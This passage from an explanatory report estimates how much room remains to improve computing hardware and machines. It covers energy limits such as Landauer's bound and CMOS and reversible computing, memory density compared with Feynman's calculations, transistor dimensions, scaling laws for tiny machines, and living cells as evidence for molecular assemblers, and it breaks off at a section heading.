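$Q_S$ is the energy lost per switch and $N_T$ is the number of switches per operation. The second term is the energy needed to charge $N$ wires of average length $L$ to a voltage $V$. $C_L$ is the wire's capacitance per metre, which determines how much charge each metre needs to reach that voltage.

| Quantity | Range used | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules |
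| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

The number of switches comes from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders, which add three bits, and 4 half adders, which add two. These parts contain 368 transistors in total. Ho and colleagues reduced this to 300 because engineers can usually save some transistors by designing a circuit as a whole. About a tenth of the transistors on a typical chip switch in each cycle, so the minimum is 30. The maximum is 3,000 because a real chip needs many more transistors to control the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every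 16-bit operation it completes in a cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800.

With every quantity at the middle of its range, the two terms are almost equal, at 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for wiring. Earlier estimates mostly considered switching alone.

A third source of energy use is leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off. With older flat transistors, a chip with 80 billion transistors, as many as the H100 has, would leak about 520 watts, most of its power budget. Fin-shaped transistors cut this to about 0.01 watts, and Ho and colleagues expect it could fall to around 10⁻⁵ watts, so they left leakage out of the final sum.

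They then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. The circuitry of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of digits, so they divided by 16 to get a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, so the ceiling is 207 times higher. In their online summary, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 for this ratio.

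The optimistic ends of these ranges would be hard to reach. The lowest value in the table depends on a tenfold reduction in the capacitance of wires, which has hardly changed since 2007. Very low voltages are also a problem because, at room temperature, lowering a transistor's control voltage by 60 millivolts reduces its current at most tenfold. At 0.1 volts, the "on" current could therefore be at most about 46 times the "off" current.

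The factors of 10 and 200 differ mainly in which improvements they include. Frank and Edwards consider how far the energy of a transistor's signal can fall, but keep today's overhead from wires and other gates. Ho and colleagues also allow for shorter wires and simpler control circuits. The smaller factor therefore suits a forecast that expects only better transistors, and the larger suits one that also expects better chip designs.

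### From erasures to arithmetic

Davidson and colleagues got the largest estimate of the gap, about 6.5 orders of magnitude, by starting from the Landauer limit itself. They reasoned that an operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At the limit, one joule is then enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with the roughly 10¹³ they give for present chips.

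A multiplier made of ordinary gates needs far more than ten erasures, because each gate discards its own inputs. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues work out the loss for one AND gate. Two random inputs contain 2 bits of information. The output is 1 in one case out of four, so it contains 0.81 bits. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 0.82 $kT$ of heat. (Landauer's own figure of 1.18 $kT$ was an arithmetic slip.) An XOR gate, whose output is 1 when its inputs differ, loses exactly 1 bit.

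An 8-bit version of the multiplier design that Ho and colleagues used has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. A full adder contains five gates and a half adder two, so the total is 320 gates, which lose about 360 bits if their inputs are random. AI chips usually add each product to a running total, and chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. With a 32-bit adder included, the circuit loses an average of about 270 bits per operation.

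This count could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Floating-point numbers need a smaller multiplier but extra circuits to line up the digits, and operations on mostly zero inputs lose less information than operations on random ones. In an extreme example from DeBenedictis and colleagues, an artificial synapse seldom receives anything new to learn, so it loses less than a thousandth of a bit per step. But for ordinary arithmetic, 300 erasures per operation is a much better estimate than 10. Using 300 lowers the maximum efficiency to about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule and the headroom from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 5.

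Ten erasures per operation would be reasonable for a multiplier that worked reversibly inside and discarded information only at the end, but Davidson and colleagues present their figure as a limit for non-reversible computing. If each erasure also dissipates the full signal energy of 40 $kT$, as in an ordinary circuit, the headroom falls to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. Together, the two corrections reduce the original estimate by a factor of about 1,500.

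### Chips on sale in 2026

By Nvidia's specifications, the B200, an AI chip on sale in 2026, draws up to 1,000 watts. It performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, twice as many on 8-bit numbers and four times as many on 4-bit numbers. It therefore achieves 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule at 8 bits, less than half the 10¹³ that Davidson and colleagues used for current chips.

| Ceiling | 8-bit operations per joule | Headroom over the B200 |
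|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation (Davidson and colleagues) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7,000,000 |
| Landauer limit, 300 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 260,000 |
| 300 erasures per operation, each wasting a 40 $kT$ signal | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 4,600 |
| Best CMOS chip (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 260 |
| Present designs with the best CMOS transistors (Frank and Edwards) | about 5 × 10¹³ | about 10 |

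The last row uses the 2023 estimate for transistors, and the B200 gives little reason to change that estimate. The B200 uses much the same generation of transistors as the H100, so its higher efficiency comes mostly from its design. For the other rows, a newer chip three times as efficient as the B200 would reduce the headroom by half an order of magnitude.

Headroom also depends on numerical precision. By Ho and colleagues' ceiling, the B200's headroom is about 130 at 16 bits, 260 at 8 bits and 520 at 4 bits. Halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed, but it cuts the circuitry a multiplier needs to a quarter, which raises the ceiling fourfold, so the headroom doubles. A forecaster who compared the 4-bit ceiling with the B200's 16-bit efficiency would get a headroom of about 2,100, which is 16 times the correct 16-bit figure.

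### The brain's efficiency

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Frank and Edwards estimate that signals cross its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, about 7 × 10¹⁴ times a second, which works out to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal. If one signal is equivalent to one 8-bit operation, the brain is about eight times as efficient as the B200.

That equivalence is a guess, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating it and got about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Davidson and colleagues put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, which is about 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years.

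| Brain's operations per second | Operations per joule | Brain's efficiency compared with the B200 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | one ninth |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | 11 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,100 times |

If the middle estimate is right, the brain shows that a roughly tenfold improvement is possible. The lowest estimate implies no room for improvement on the brain's evidence, and only the higher ones would make the brain evidence that hundredfold gains are possible. The brain is also far from the Landauer limit, since each synaptic event uses about ten million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

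### Reversible computing

All the ceilings in the B200's table assume that the chip throws information away. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, a reversible AND gate leaves its first two bits unchanged and writes the answer on a third, which starts out blank. Landauer described such a gate in 1961 but doubted that it would be useful, because a long program would fill the machine with leftover bits. The machine would eventually have to erase them to provide blank bits for the next program.

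Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973). The leftover bits are not random, because they record the history of the calculation. The machine can therefore run the program forwards, copy the answer onto blank bits, and then run the program backwards, which turns every leftover bit blank again. Only the input and the answer remain. This takes roughly twice as many steps, plus enough memory to hold the history until the machine has undone it.

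The circuits must also avoid wasting the energy of their signals. When an ordinary chip suddenly connects a wire of capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$, half of the energy $CV^2$ from the supply becomes heat, and the other half follows when the chip discharges the wire. Engineers can avoid most of this by raising the voltage gradually over a time $t$, a method called adiabatic switching. If the path has resistance $R$, the heat is

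$$E_{\text{heat}}=CV^2\,\frac{RC}{t}$$

Making the charging ramp ten times as long cuts the heat to a tenth. A ramp that lasts 200 times as long as $RC$, the circuit's natural response time, loses a hundredth of what sudden charging does. The circuit can then return the signal's energy to the power supply for reuse. Leakage limits the saving, because a slower circuit leaks for longer. The total loss is smallest when leakage and switching contribute equally.

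Small experiments confirm the saving. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which charge moved slowly across a resistor and lost much less than $kT\ln 2$, as long as the circuit erased nothing. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* cites one such measurement, in which an operation on a bit with an energy of 30 $kT$ lost only 0.01 $kT$.

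The evidence for whole chips is much weaker. Frank and Edwards used a simple model of future transistors to estimate how much switching a chip could do within a fixed power budget. In their model, adiabatic circuits did up to about 100 times as much as the best conventional ones, or 400 times as much when both ran at the same voltage. These gains came when the chips ran slowly on very little power. The estimates did not yet include the extra circuitry that reversible programs need, or one of the main kinds of leakage. An adiabatic chip also needs a power supply that raises and lowers its voltage smoothly and takes energy back with little loss, and Frank and Edwards had only simulated theirs.

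Sandia finished the design of an adiabatic test chip in 2020. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported that its test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits. That is still far from a processor that runs useful programs on a hundredth of the usual energy.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle to reversible chips than physics. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose a reversible chip at the same price used a tenth of the energy per operation but ran at a tenth of the speed. Matching one H100 would take ten chips, so the buyer would spend an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 on electricity.

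This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the price of an H100 includes a large markup, and Ho and colleagues note that the cost of electricity is becoming comparable to the cost of making the chips. Frank and Edwards argue that heat increasingly prevents engineers from using all the transistors they can fit on a chip, especially if the transistors are stacked in layers. Slow, cool circuits could use those idle transistors. Reversible computing therefore becomes more attractive as transistors get cheaper relative to power and cooling, and a forecaster who expects it to take chips past the Landauer limit needs to predict those prices as well as the physics.

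## Working out how small and fast a machine can be

Every machine is made of atoms, so none of its parts can be smaller than an atom. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Richard Feynman (1960) worked out how much could fit into a small space if atoms were the main obstacle. He first presented the work as a talk to physicists in December 1959, when a computer filled a room. His calculations are short enough to check and remain a good model for estimating headroom.

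### Feynman's sums

Feynman began by asking whether all 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would fit on the head of a pin. A pinhead is a sixteenth of an inch, or 1.6 millimetres, across. If it were 25,000 times as wide, it would have the same area as all the encyclopaedia's pages, so the writing has to shrink by that factor. The finest detail on a page is a printed dot about 0.2 millimetres wide, roughly the smallest the eye can see. The shrunken dot would be 8 nanometres wide, or 32 metal atoms across, and would cover about 1,000 atoms. Electron microscopes of the time could already see details of one nanometre, so people could have read the result. Feynman offered $1,000 to the first person to shrink a page of text that far. According to Optics & Photonics News, Tom Newman, a graduate student at Stanford, did it in 1985 with a beam of electrons.

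Feynman then worked out how much space all the books in the world would take up if their text were stored as bits throughout a solid block, instead of as pictures on a surface. He guessed that there were 24 million different books, each as long as a volume of the encyclopaedia, which gave 10¹⁵ bits. At 100 atoms per bit, they would need 10¹⁷ atoms, which he said would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 millimetres) wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. His figure is about right, since a cubic millimetre of copper contains about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, so 10¹⁷ of them would fit in a cube 0.106 millimetres wide.

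Feynman chose cautious figures. One atom might be enough to store a bit, but he allowed a block of about 5 × 5 × 5 atoms in case some wandered. He also checked the answer against DNA, which he estimated stores a bit in about 50 atoms. By that estimate, living cells already used two to three times fewer atoms per bit than he had allowed, which supports his conclusion better than any safety margin could. Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues later counted 32 atoms per bit in DNA (*Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*).

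Nobody in 1959 could have read the cube, because that required a much sharper electron microscope, and theorems showed that steady, symmetrical lenses could not provide one. "But in every theorem there are assumptions," Feynman said, and asked why the lenses had to be symmetrical. Microscope designers later dropped that assumption, and a team at Cornell University has reached a resolution of 0.039 nanometres, about 25 times finer than that of the microscopes Feynman knew.

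Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, counts five places where Feynman said that he did not know how to do something but that no law of physics forbade it. Feynman's calculations therefore support only the weakest conclusion of a headroom argument, that something is physically possible.

### Comparing today's memory with the cube

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's cube with a two-terabyte memory card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits. This is 1/57 of Feynman's 10¹⁵ bits, and they conclude that engineers have come within three orders of magnitude of his figure. But they compare total bits, not bits per unit of volume. They take the card's storage to be 0.6 millimetres on each side, about 100 times the volume of Feynman's cube. Even with those dimensions, Feynman's cube would hold 6,000 times as many bits per unit of volume.

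A microSD card measures about 15 × 11 × 1 millimetres, or 165 cubic millimetres, and stores about 10¹¹ bits per cubic millimetre. Feynman's cube would store 4.9 × 10¹⁷ bits per cubic millimetre, 4.6 million times as many.

The storage could not fit in 0.6 millimetres even with the best flash memory, the type used in such cards. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip that stores 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre, a record for its type. At that density, a chip 0.6 millimetres square would hold about 14 billion bits, so the card would need a stack of 1,300 such chips.

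Kioxia's chip has 332 layers of memory cells, with four bits in each cell. Dividing the chip's area among the cells in one layer gives each a square about 190 nanometres wide, which is large for modern electronics, so the density comes from stacking. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) describes memory makers shifting from shrinking features to stacking and bonding layers. If each layer is about 45 nanometres thick, the stack is 15 micrometres high and stores 2.5 × 10¹² bits per cubic millimetre. Feynman's cube is still about 200,000 times denser, and each bit in the stack takes up some 20 million atoms. Most of the rest of the gap between the card and Feynman's cube comes from the card's casing and the silicon that supports the cells.

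Experimenters have come much closer by storing bits in the positions of single atoms. Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, covered a copper surface with a grid of chlorine atoms and left some places empty. A chlorine atom and an empty place next to it make one bit, and swapping them changes a 0 to a 1. They used the fine needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 8,128 such bits to spell out a passage from Feynman's talk. The memory's single layer stores 0.78 bits per square nanometre, 20 times as many as Kioxia's 332-layer chip. *Detecting and Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) reported 1.36 bits per square nanometre on silicon, though with only 24 bits and at 4.5 kelvin.

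DNA is denser still. *Color-Rule-Function Encoding for Combinatorial Memory* (2026) gives its maximum density as about 10¹⁸ bits per square millimetre, but the figure makes sense only per cubic millimetre. One base pair stores two bits in about a cubic nanometre, so a cubic millimetre could hold about 2 × 10¹⁸ bits.

| Memory | Bits per cubic millimetre | Density of Feynman's cube compared with it |
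|---|---|---|
| Two-terabyte microSD card | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 4,600,000 times |
| Memory layers of the best flash chip | 2.5 × 10¹² | 200,000 times |
| Kalff and colleagues' atoms, if stacked in layers 5 nanometres apart | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 times |
| DNA | 2 × 10¹⁸ | one quarter |

People want speed from a memory as well as density. Kalff and colleagues needed about two minutes to rewrite a block of 64 bits, whereas Kioxia's chip writes more than a billion times as fast. Kalff's team took a minute to read a block, and at that rate Feynman's library would take 30 million years to read. They expect faster electronics could read a million bits a second, but the library would still take 30 years. More needles working in parallel would help, but Bennewitz and colleagues point out that smaller bits give weaker signals, so the reader has to spend longer on each one to distinguish it from noise. The gap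 of several million in density is therefore good evidence about archives, which people seldom read, but poor evidence about a computer's working memory.

### The real size of a "2-nanometre" transistor

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025, as TechSpot reported. Such names have not matched any measurable dimension since about the 22- or 28-nanometre generation, and the dimensions of "2-nanometre" chips can vary between companies, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

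In a transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate turns a current on or off. The semiconductor industry's 2021 roadmap projected that gates of this generation would be about 14 nanometres long and 45 nanometres apart from centre to centre, with the closest wires 20 nanometres apart. TSMC reports that the densest memory on its finished chips holds about 38 million bits per square millimetre. Each bit normally takes six transistors, so each transistor occupies the area of a square about 66 nanometres wide. A forecaster who assumed a square 2 nanometres wide would overestimate the present density about a thousandfold and underestimate the remaining room for improvement by the same factor.

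The gate itself has much less room to shrink. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites a 2015 estimate that a gate shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres would let thermal noise switch the transistor at random. That leaves room to shrink by about a factor of three from 14 nanometres. The estimate depends on the material, and a team at Tsinghua University has made a single transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, though making billions on a chip is far harder. Engineers can also stack transistors, as flash makers stack memory cells, and TSMC has built a working circuit this way with gates 48 nanometres apart.

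Feynman suggested that computers could have wires 10 to 100 atoms thick. If wires 20 nanometres apart are about 10 nanometres wide, they are about 40 copper atoms across. Chipmakers have therefore reached his figure for wires, but they are still five orders of magnitude short of his figure for memory.

### What changes when a machine shrinks

Feynman also imagined a car 4,000 times smaller than usual, about a millimetre long. Scaling laws, which describe how each property changes with size, let engineers predict how such a machine would behave. Drexler worked out a set of these laws in *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book on molecular machines. Suppose every length shrinks by a factor $L$, while the materials, the stress (force per unit area) and the speed of the moving parts stay the same.

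If every dimension of a machine shrinks by a factor of $L$, the force a part can carry falls by a factor of $L^2$, because it depends on the part's cross-section. Weight depends on volume and falls by a factor of $L^3$, so the part is $L$ times as strong for its weight. Moving parts travel a shorter distance at the same speed, so they repeat their movements $L$ times as often. Power is force times speed and falls by a factor of $L^2$, so each kilogram of machine delivers $L$ times as much power.

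If a machine is made $L$ times smaller in each dimension and still wastes the same share of its power, each cubic millimetre produces $L$ times as much heat, but the heat has less distance to travel to get out. When heat escapes by conduction, the temperature rise is proportional to the heat per unit of volume times the square of that distance, so it falls by a factor of $L$.

| Property | Change | Full-size car | Car 4,000 times smaller |
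|---|---|---|---|
| Length | divide by $L$ | 4 metres | 1 millimetre |
| Weight | divide by $L^3$ | 1,600 kilograms | 25 micrograms |
| Load the roof can carry, compared with the car's weight | multiply by $L$ | 2 times | 8,000 times |
| Engine speed | multiply by $L$ | 50 turns a second | 200,000 turns a second |
| Power | divide by $L^2$ | 100 kilowatts | 6 milliwatts |
| Power per kilogram | multiply by $L$ | 63 watts | 250 kilowatts |
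| Temperature rise inside | divide by $L$ | 80 °C | 0.02 °C |

The small car could not burn petrol, because heat would escape too quickly for the fuel to explode. Feynman suggested giving it electricity from outside.

The results depend on what the forecaster assumes will stay the same as a machine shrinks. Union College's *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems* gives the example of a one-centimetre cube, pushed with a force of one newton, that is scaled down to one nanometre. The force must fall to 10⁻¹⁴ newtons to keep the stress the same, but to 10⁻²¹ newtons, ten million times less, to keep the acceleration the same.

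Calculations for real materials support the law for frequency. Roukes's *Nanoelectromechanical Systems* lists calculated frequencies for silicon carbide beams fixed at both ends. A beam 100 micrometres long vibrates 120,000 times a second, and one a thousandth as long vibrates 12 billion times a second. The law gives a 1,000-fold increase for a beam of the same proportions, but the increase here is 100,000-fold because the short beam is also 100 times as thick relative to its length. *Scaling down an insect-size microrobot, HAMR-VI into HAMR-Jr* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a walking robot half as long and wide as its predecessor, and predicts the same top speed, which is twice as many body lengths a second.

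The speed of sound limits how many movements a machine part can make each second, because a push travels through a solid no faster than sound does. For a material of stiffness $E$ and density $\rho$, this speed is about $\sqrt{E/\rho}$, or 17 kilometres a second in diamond. A push therefore needs about 6 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cross a diamond part 100 nanometres long. For a part one nanometre long, the limit is about 10¹³ movements a second, close to the rate at which atoms in a solid vibrate. Mechanical computers would therefore be no faster than electronic ones. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) gives a switching time of about 100 picoseconds for Drexler's mechanical logic gates and a few picoseconds for modern transistors.

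Small machines have a greater advantage in output. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a claim that parts a million times smaller would make a factory a million times as productive for its weight. The scaling laws imply this, but they also imply that each kilogram of the factory would use a million times as much power. A large block of tiny machines gets hot, even though one alone stays cool, because heat from the middle has to cross the whole block. The 64 billion millimetre cars that could fit in the space of one full-size car would together deliver 400 megawatts, 4,000 times the full-size car's power.

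Heat would limit how densely Drexler's mechanical computers could be packed. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, each computer would be 400 nanometres wide and use about 60 billionths of a watt. A cubic centimetre packed with them would produce about a million watts of heat. Drexler estimates that a very good cooling system could remove about 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, so the computers could fill at most a tenth of the space if all of them ran at once. Heat already limits the clock speeds of ordinary chips, and Constantin notes that those speeds have stayed flat since 2004.

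Power density is also easy to exaggerate. Union College compares a car's gearbox, which transmits about 4 million watts per cubic metre, with a one-nanometre cube that transmits a force of a billionth of a newton at one metre a second. The cube's power density is 10¹⁸ watts per cubic metre, 250 billion times the gearbox's. The difference in size explains a factor of only about 300 million. The remaining factor of 800 comes from assuming a much higher stress in the small machine, which has nothing to do with shrinking it.

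### Where the scaling laws fail

Small parts stick together through van der Waals forces, the weak short-range attraction between all molecules. When a rounded part touches a flat one, this attraction falls in proportion to size, while weight falls with the cube of size. In a car 4,000 times smaller, parts would stick 16 million times as strongly relative to their weight. Feynman warned that a nut would stay on its bolt even after it was unscrewed.

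Wear is harder to predict. By the scaling laws, a smaller part wears out sooner because it has less material to lose. Union College calculates that a part which normally lasts a year would last about 30 milliseconds if it were a billion times smaller. But the calculation assumes that material wears away continuously, whereas a surface loses whole atoms. The scaling law therefore fails at this scale, and the calculation doesn't show that tiny bearings must fail. Friction is more of a concern for designers. Rintamaki reports that later researchers found more ways for nanoscale machines to lose energy than Drexler had included.

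Surfaces matter more in smaller objects because a larger share of the atoms are on the outside. That share is about 0.6% in a cube 1,000 atoms wide and 49% in a cube 10 atoms wide. Roukes compared vibrating devices of many sizes and found that smaller ones lose their energy in fewer vibrations, with the number roughly proportional to the device's size. Stray molecules that settle on the surface also change a small device's frequency.

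Heat makes every part jiggle, and smaller parts are less stiff, so they jiggle further. A part with stiffness $k_s$, in newtons per metre, typically strays from its position by

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{kT}{k_s}}$$

A diamond arm 100 nanometres long and 10 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 2.5 newtons per metre at its tip. At room temperature, thermal motion shifts the tip by about 0.04 nanometres, a quarter of the distance between bonded carbon atoms, so the arm could place single atoms. The tip of an arm of the same shape in hard plastic, which is about a thousand times less stiff, would shift by 1.3 nanometres, the width of several atoms. This is why Drexler's designs rely on materials like diamond. The molecular machines in living cells are much softer and have to work in other ways.

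Thermal motion also erases memories. Bennewitz and colleagues estimate that each atom in their silicon memory would jump out of place about once every three years at room temperature. At that rate, a memory with Feynman's 10¹⁵ bits would have ten million jumps a second. The energy barrier that holds each atom in place is about 48 $kT$. Raising it to 82 $kT$ would reduce the errors to about one a year across the whole memory, so a modest increase in bond strength would solve the problem.

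Electrons can pass through thin barriers that they lack the energy to climb over, an effect known as quantum tunnelling. The resulting current falls exponentially as the barrier gets thicker. Using the figures Bennewitz and colleagues give for their microscope, we can calculate that the current rises sevenfold when the needle moves 0.1 nanometres closer to the surface. By the same formula, thinning a barrier from 1 nanometre to 0.5 would increase the leak about 20,000 times. Leakage from tunnelling stopped chipmakers from thinning the insulation in their transistors any further.

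Atoms also limit precision. Feynman stopped at a 4,000-fold reduction because a car's parts have to be accurate to about 10 micrometres, which shrinks to only 10 atoms at that scale. A design that tolerated larger errors could shrink further. Roukes cites simulations in which the usual formulas for stiffness and vibration hold until a part is only tens of atoms across. Rintamaki would abandon these formulas for all nanoscale machines because they ignore individual atoms. He has a good case for heat, which can cross a very small solid without spreading out in the usual way, but Roukes has better evidence on stiffness.

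When a machine fails at small sizes, sometimes it only needs a different design. Ordinary electric motors use magnets, and magnetic force falls with the fourth power of size, according to Union College's *Scaling of Electromagnetic Systems*. In a motor 4,000 times smaller, the force would be 16 million times weaker relative to the load the parts could carry. Attraction between electric charges falls only with the square of size if the electric field stays the same, so builders of very small machines often use that instead. *Impact of transduction scaling laws on nanoelectromechanical systems* (2019) finds that the usual formula underestimates this electrical force because it leaves out the field that bulges beyond the edges of the charged plates.

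## Using living cells as proof that molecular machines are possible

Living cells contain working machines only nanometres across, so scaling laws are not the only evidence that machines can be this small. Cells' machines are soft, work in water and make mistakes. They are strong evidence that people could build other machines of the same kind, but much weaker evidence for the hard, dry machines that many nanotechnology forecasts assume.

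### What cells can do

A ribosome is a machine that builds proteins. A protein is a long chain of amino acids, molecules of about ten to 25 atoms each, which folds into a working shape. The instructions come on a strand of messenger RNA. The ribosome moves along the strand three letters at a time, and each group of three determines which of some twenty amino acids joins the chain next. A ribosome will follow any instructions in this code, including ones people have written, as the mRNA vaccines against covid showed.

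According to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022), a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while laboratory equipment needs two and a half minutes for each one. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four chains of about 144 amino acids each. A ribosome makes one of these chains in a little over a minute, and the laboratory equipment would take six hours.

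Ribosomes insert the wrong amino acid roughly once in every few thousand. At a rate of one in 3,000, about one haemoglobin molecule in six would contain a mistake. Cells survive these mistakes because they constantly break down and replace their proteins, and because most single mistakes do little harm.

Cells also have rotary motors. One of them, ATP synthase, makes ATP, the molecule that most of a cell's machinery uses as fuel. Protons flowing through a membrane turn a ring of proteins, and the ring turns a shaft. The shaft forces three pockets in a fixed outer part to change shape, and one after another, each pocket presses two smaller molecules together to make one ATP. Bacteria use a larger motor to spin the tails they swim with. According to Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*, the *Salmonella* motor is about 26 nanometres wide, and researchers have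 imaged 175 of its protein parts, which come in about a dozen kinds.

Whole cells copy themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day.

### What the proof covers

An existence proof shows that a level of performance is possible under the conditions that produced it. If a design changes the material, the surroundings or the range of products, each change needs its own evidence.

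The molecular assembler is the most important machine in forecasts about nanotechnology. This proposed device would build almost any stiff solid by putting atoms or small molecules in place, so it could build another assembler. It differs from a cell in nearly every respect.

| | Living cells | Proposed dry assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Water, in a narrow range of temperatures | Vacuum or an inert fluid |
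| Material | Folded protein chains, held in shape by weak bonds | Diamond and similar solids |
| How parts meet | They drift at random until matching surfaces stick | Mechanical arms carry them |
| Products | Proteins and what proteins can make, such as wood and bone | A wide range of stiff solids |
| Errors | Common and mostly harmless | One misplaced atom could ruin a part |
| Time to copy itself | About 20 minutes for fast bacteria, up to a day for algae | About an hour, by calculation |

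Cells prove that everything in the middle column is possible, but not that anything in the right-hand column is. The rows also depend on each other. Random drifting works only in a liquid and with parts soft enough to separate after a bad fit, so a designer who removes the water must also find another way to bring the parts together.

Birds were similar evidence that flight was possible, but Works in Progress notes that machines built to flap their wings are far less capable than aeroplanes. Someone reasoning from birds in 1850 would have correctly concluded that machines could fly, but would have got the design wrong. The evidence for fixed wings and engines had to come from other sources.

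### Why evolution may have left room

If cells were already close to the best possible machines, improving on them would gain little. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that cells are far from that limit, because natural selection works slowly and in small steps.

A helpful mutation spreads one generation at a time. If it gives an advantage $s$ in a population of $N$, spreading to everyone takes about

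$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. A gene that gives its owners a 3% advantage therefore needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Only about 6% of such mutations spread at all, and the rest die out by chance. In a population of a million, the time rises to 921 generations. (The website gives 2,763, but that matches an advantage of 1%.)

Each step also has to be useful by itself. Suppose an improvement needs five genes at once, and a tenth of the population has each one. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so selection can rarely favour the combination. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and climbs back up to the throat, a distance of about 4.6 metres. The route was direct in fish, and it grew longer as necks did, because a shorter route would have taken several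 simultaneous changes, none of them useful without the others.

The website's other argument is that engineers could use stronger materials than protein. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 120 $kT$ at room temperature. The forces that fold a protein are at least ten and perhaps hundreds of times weaker. Weak forces made proteins easy to evolve, because a small change to the chain often gives a slightly different shape that still works. Engineers don't need their materials to evolve easily, so they could use diamond.

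Evolution does miss good designs, but this argument leaves out what weak bonds do for a cell. Because thermal motion can make and break these bonds, proteins can fold themselves, change shape as they work and come apart for reuse. A designer who replaces weak bonds with strong ones gains strength but has to find other ways to provide these abilities.

The argument also doesn't show how much room for improvement evolution left in any particular property. *If Anyone Builds It* itself describes the rotary motors in cells as extremely efficient. Evolution could have left much room to improve the strength of materials but very little to improve the efficiency of ATP synthase, one of these motors. Finding out how much room remains in a given property requires a calculation for a specific design.

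### Drexler's plan

In his first paper on the subject, in 1981, Eric Drexler pointed out that proteins already serve as motors, pumps, cables, drive shafts and conveyor belts. He argued that people who learned to design proteins could build machines out of them, then use those to make a second generation of machines that would be made of harder materials and work without water. *Engines of creation 2.0* (Drexler 2006), an updated edition of his popular 1986 book, bases the case for assemblers on the machines in living things, chemists' success in making complicated molecules, and the laws of physics.

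*Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, develops the second generation. Its central idea is mechanosynthesis, building structures by mechanically placing atoms or small molecules where they should bond. Molecules in ordinary chemistry collide at random, so a reactive molecule may react at any suitable spot it meets, whereas a mechanical arm holds the molecule so that it can reach only the right one. A stiff diamond arm would stay still enough to do this even at room temperature.

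Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes this approach as essentially mechanical, with hard materials and tiny cogs. The designs are very small even by biology's standards. One set of planetary gears has about 3,500 atoms, compared with about 10,000 in haemoglobin and more than 100,000 in a ribosome. Drexler's rough sketch of a robot arm would have needed millions of atoms, but a later design needed only 2,596. Drexler's size estimates were therefore cautious, but all of these designs exist only on paper and in simulations.

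The speed in the last row of the table is demanding. To copy itself in an hour, an assembler made of a billion atoms would have to place about 280,000 atoms a second if it placed them one at a time. It could make fewer placements per second if it used larger ready-made pieces, as ribosomes do.

### An artificial red blood cell

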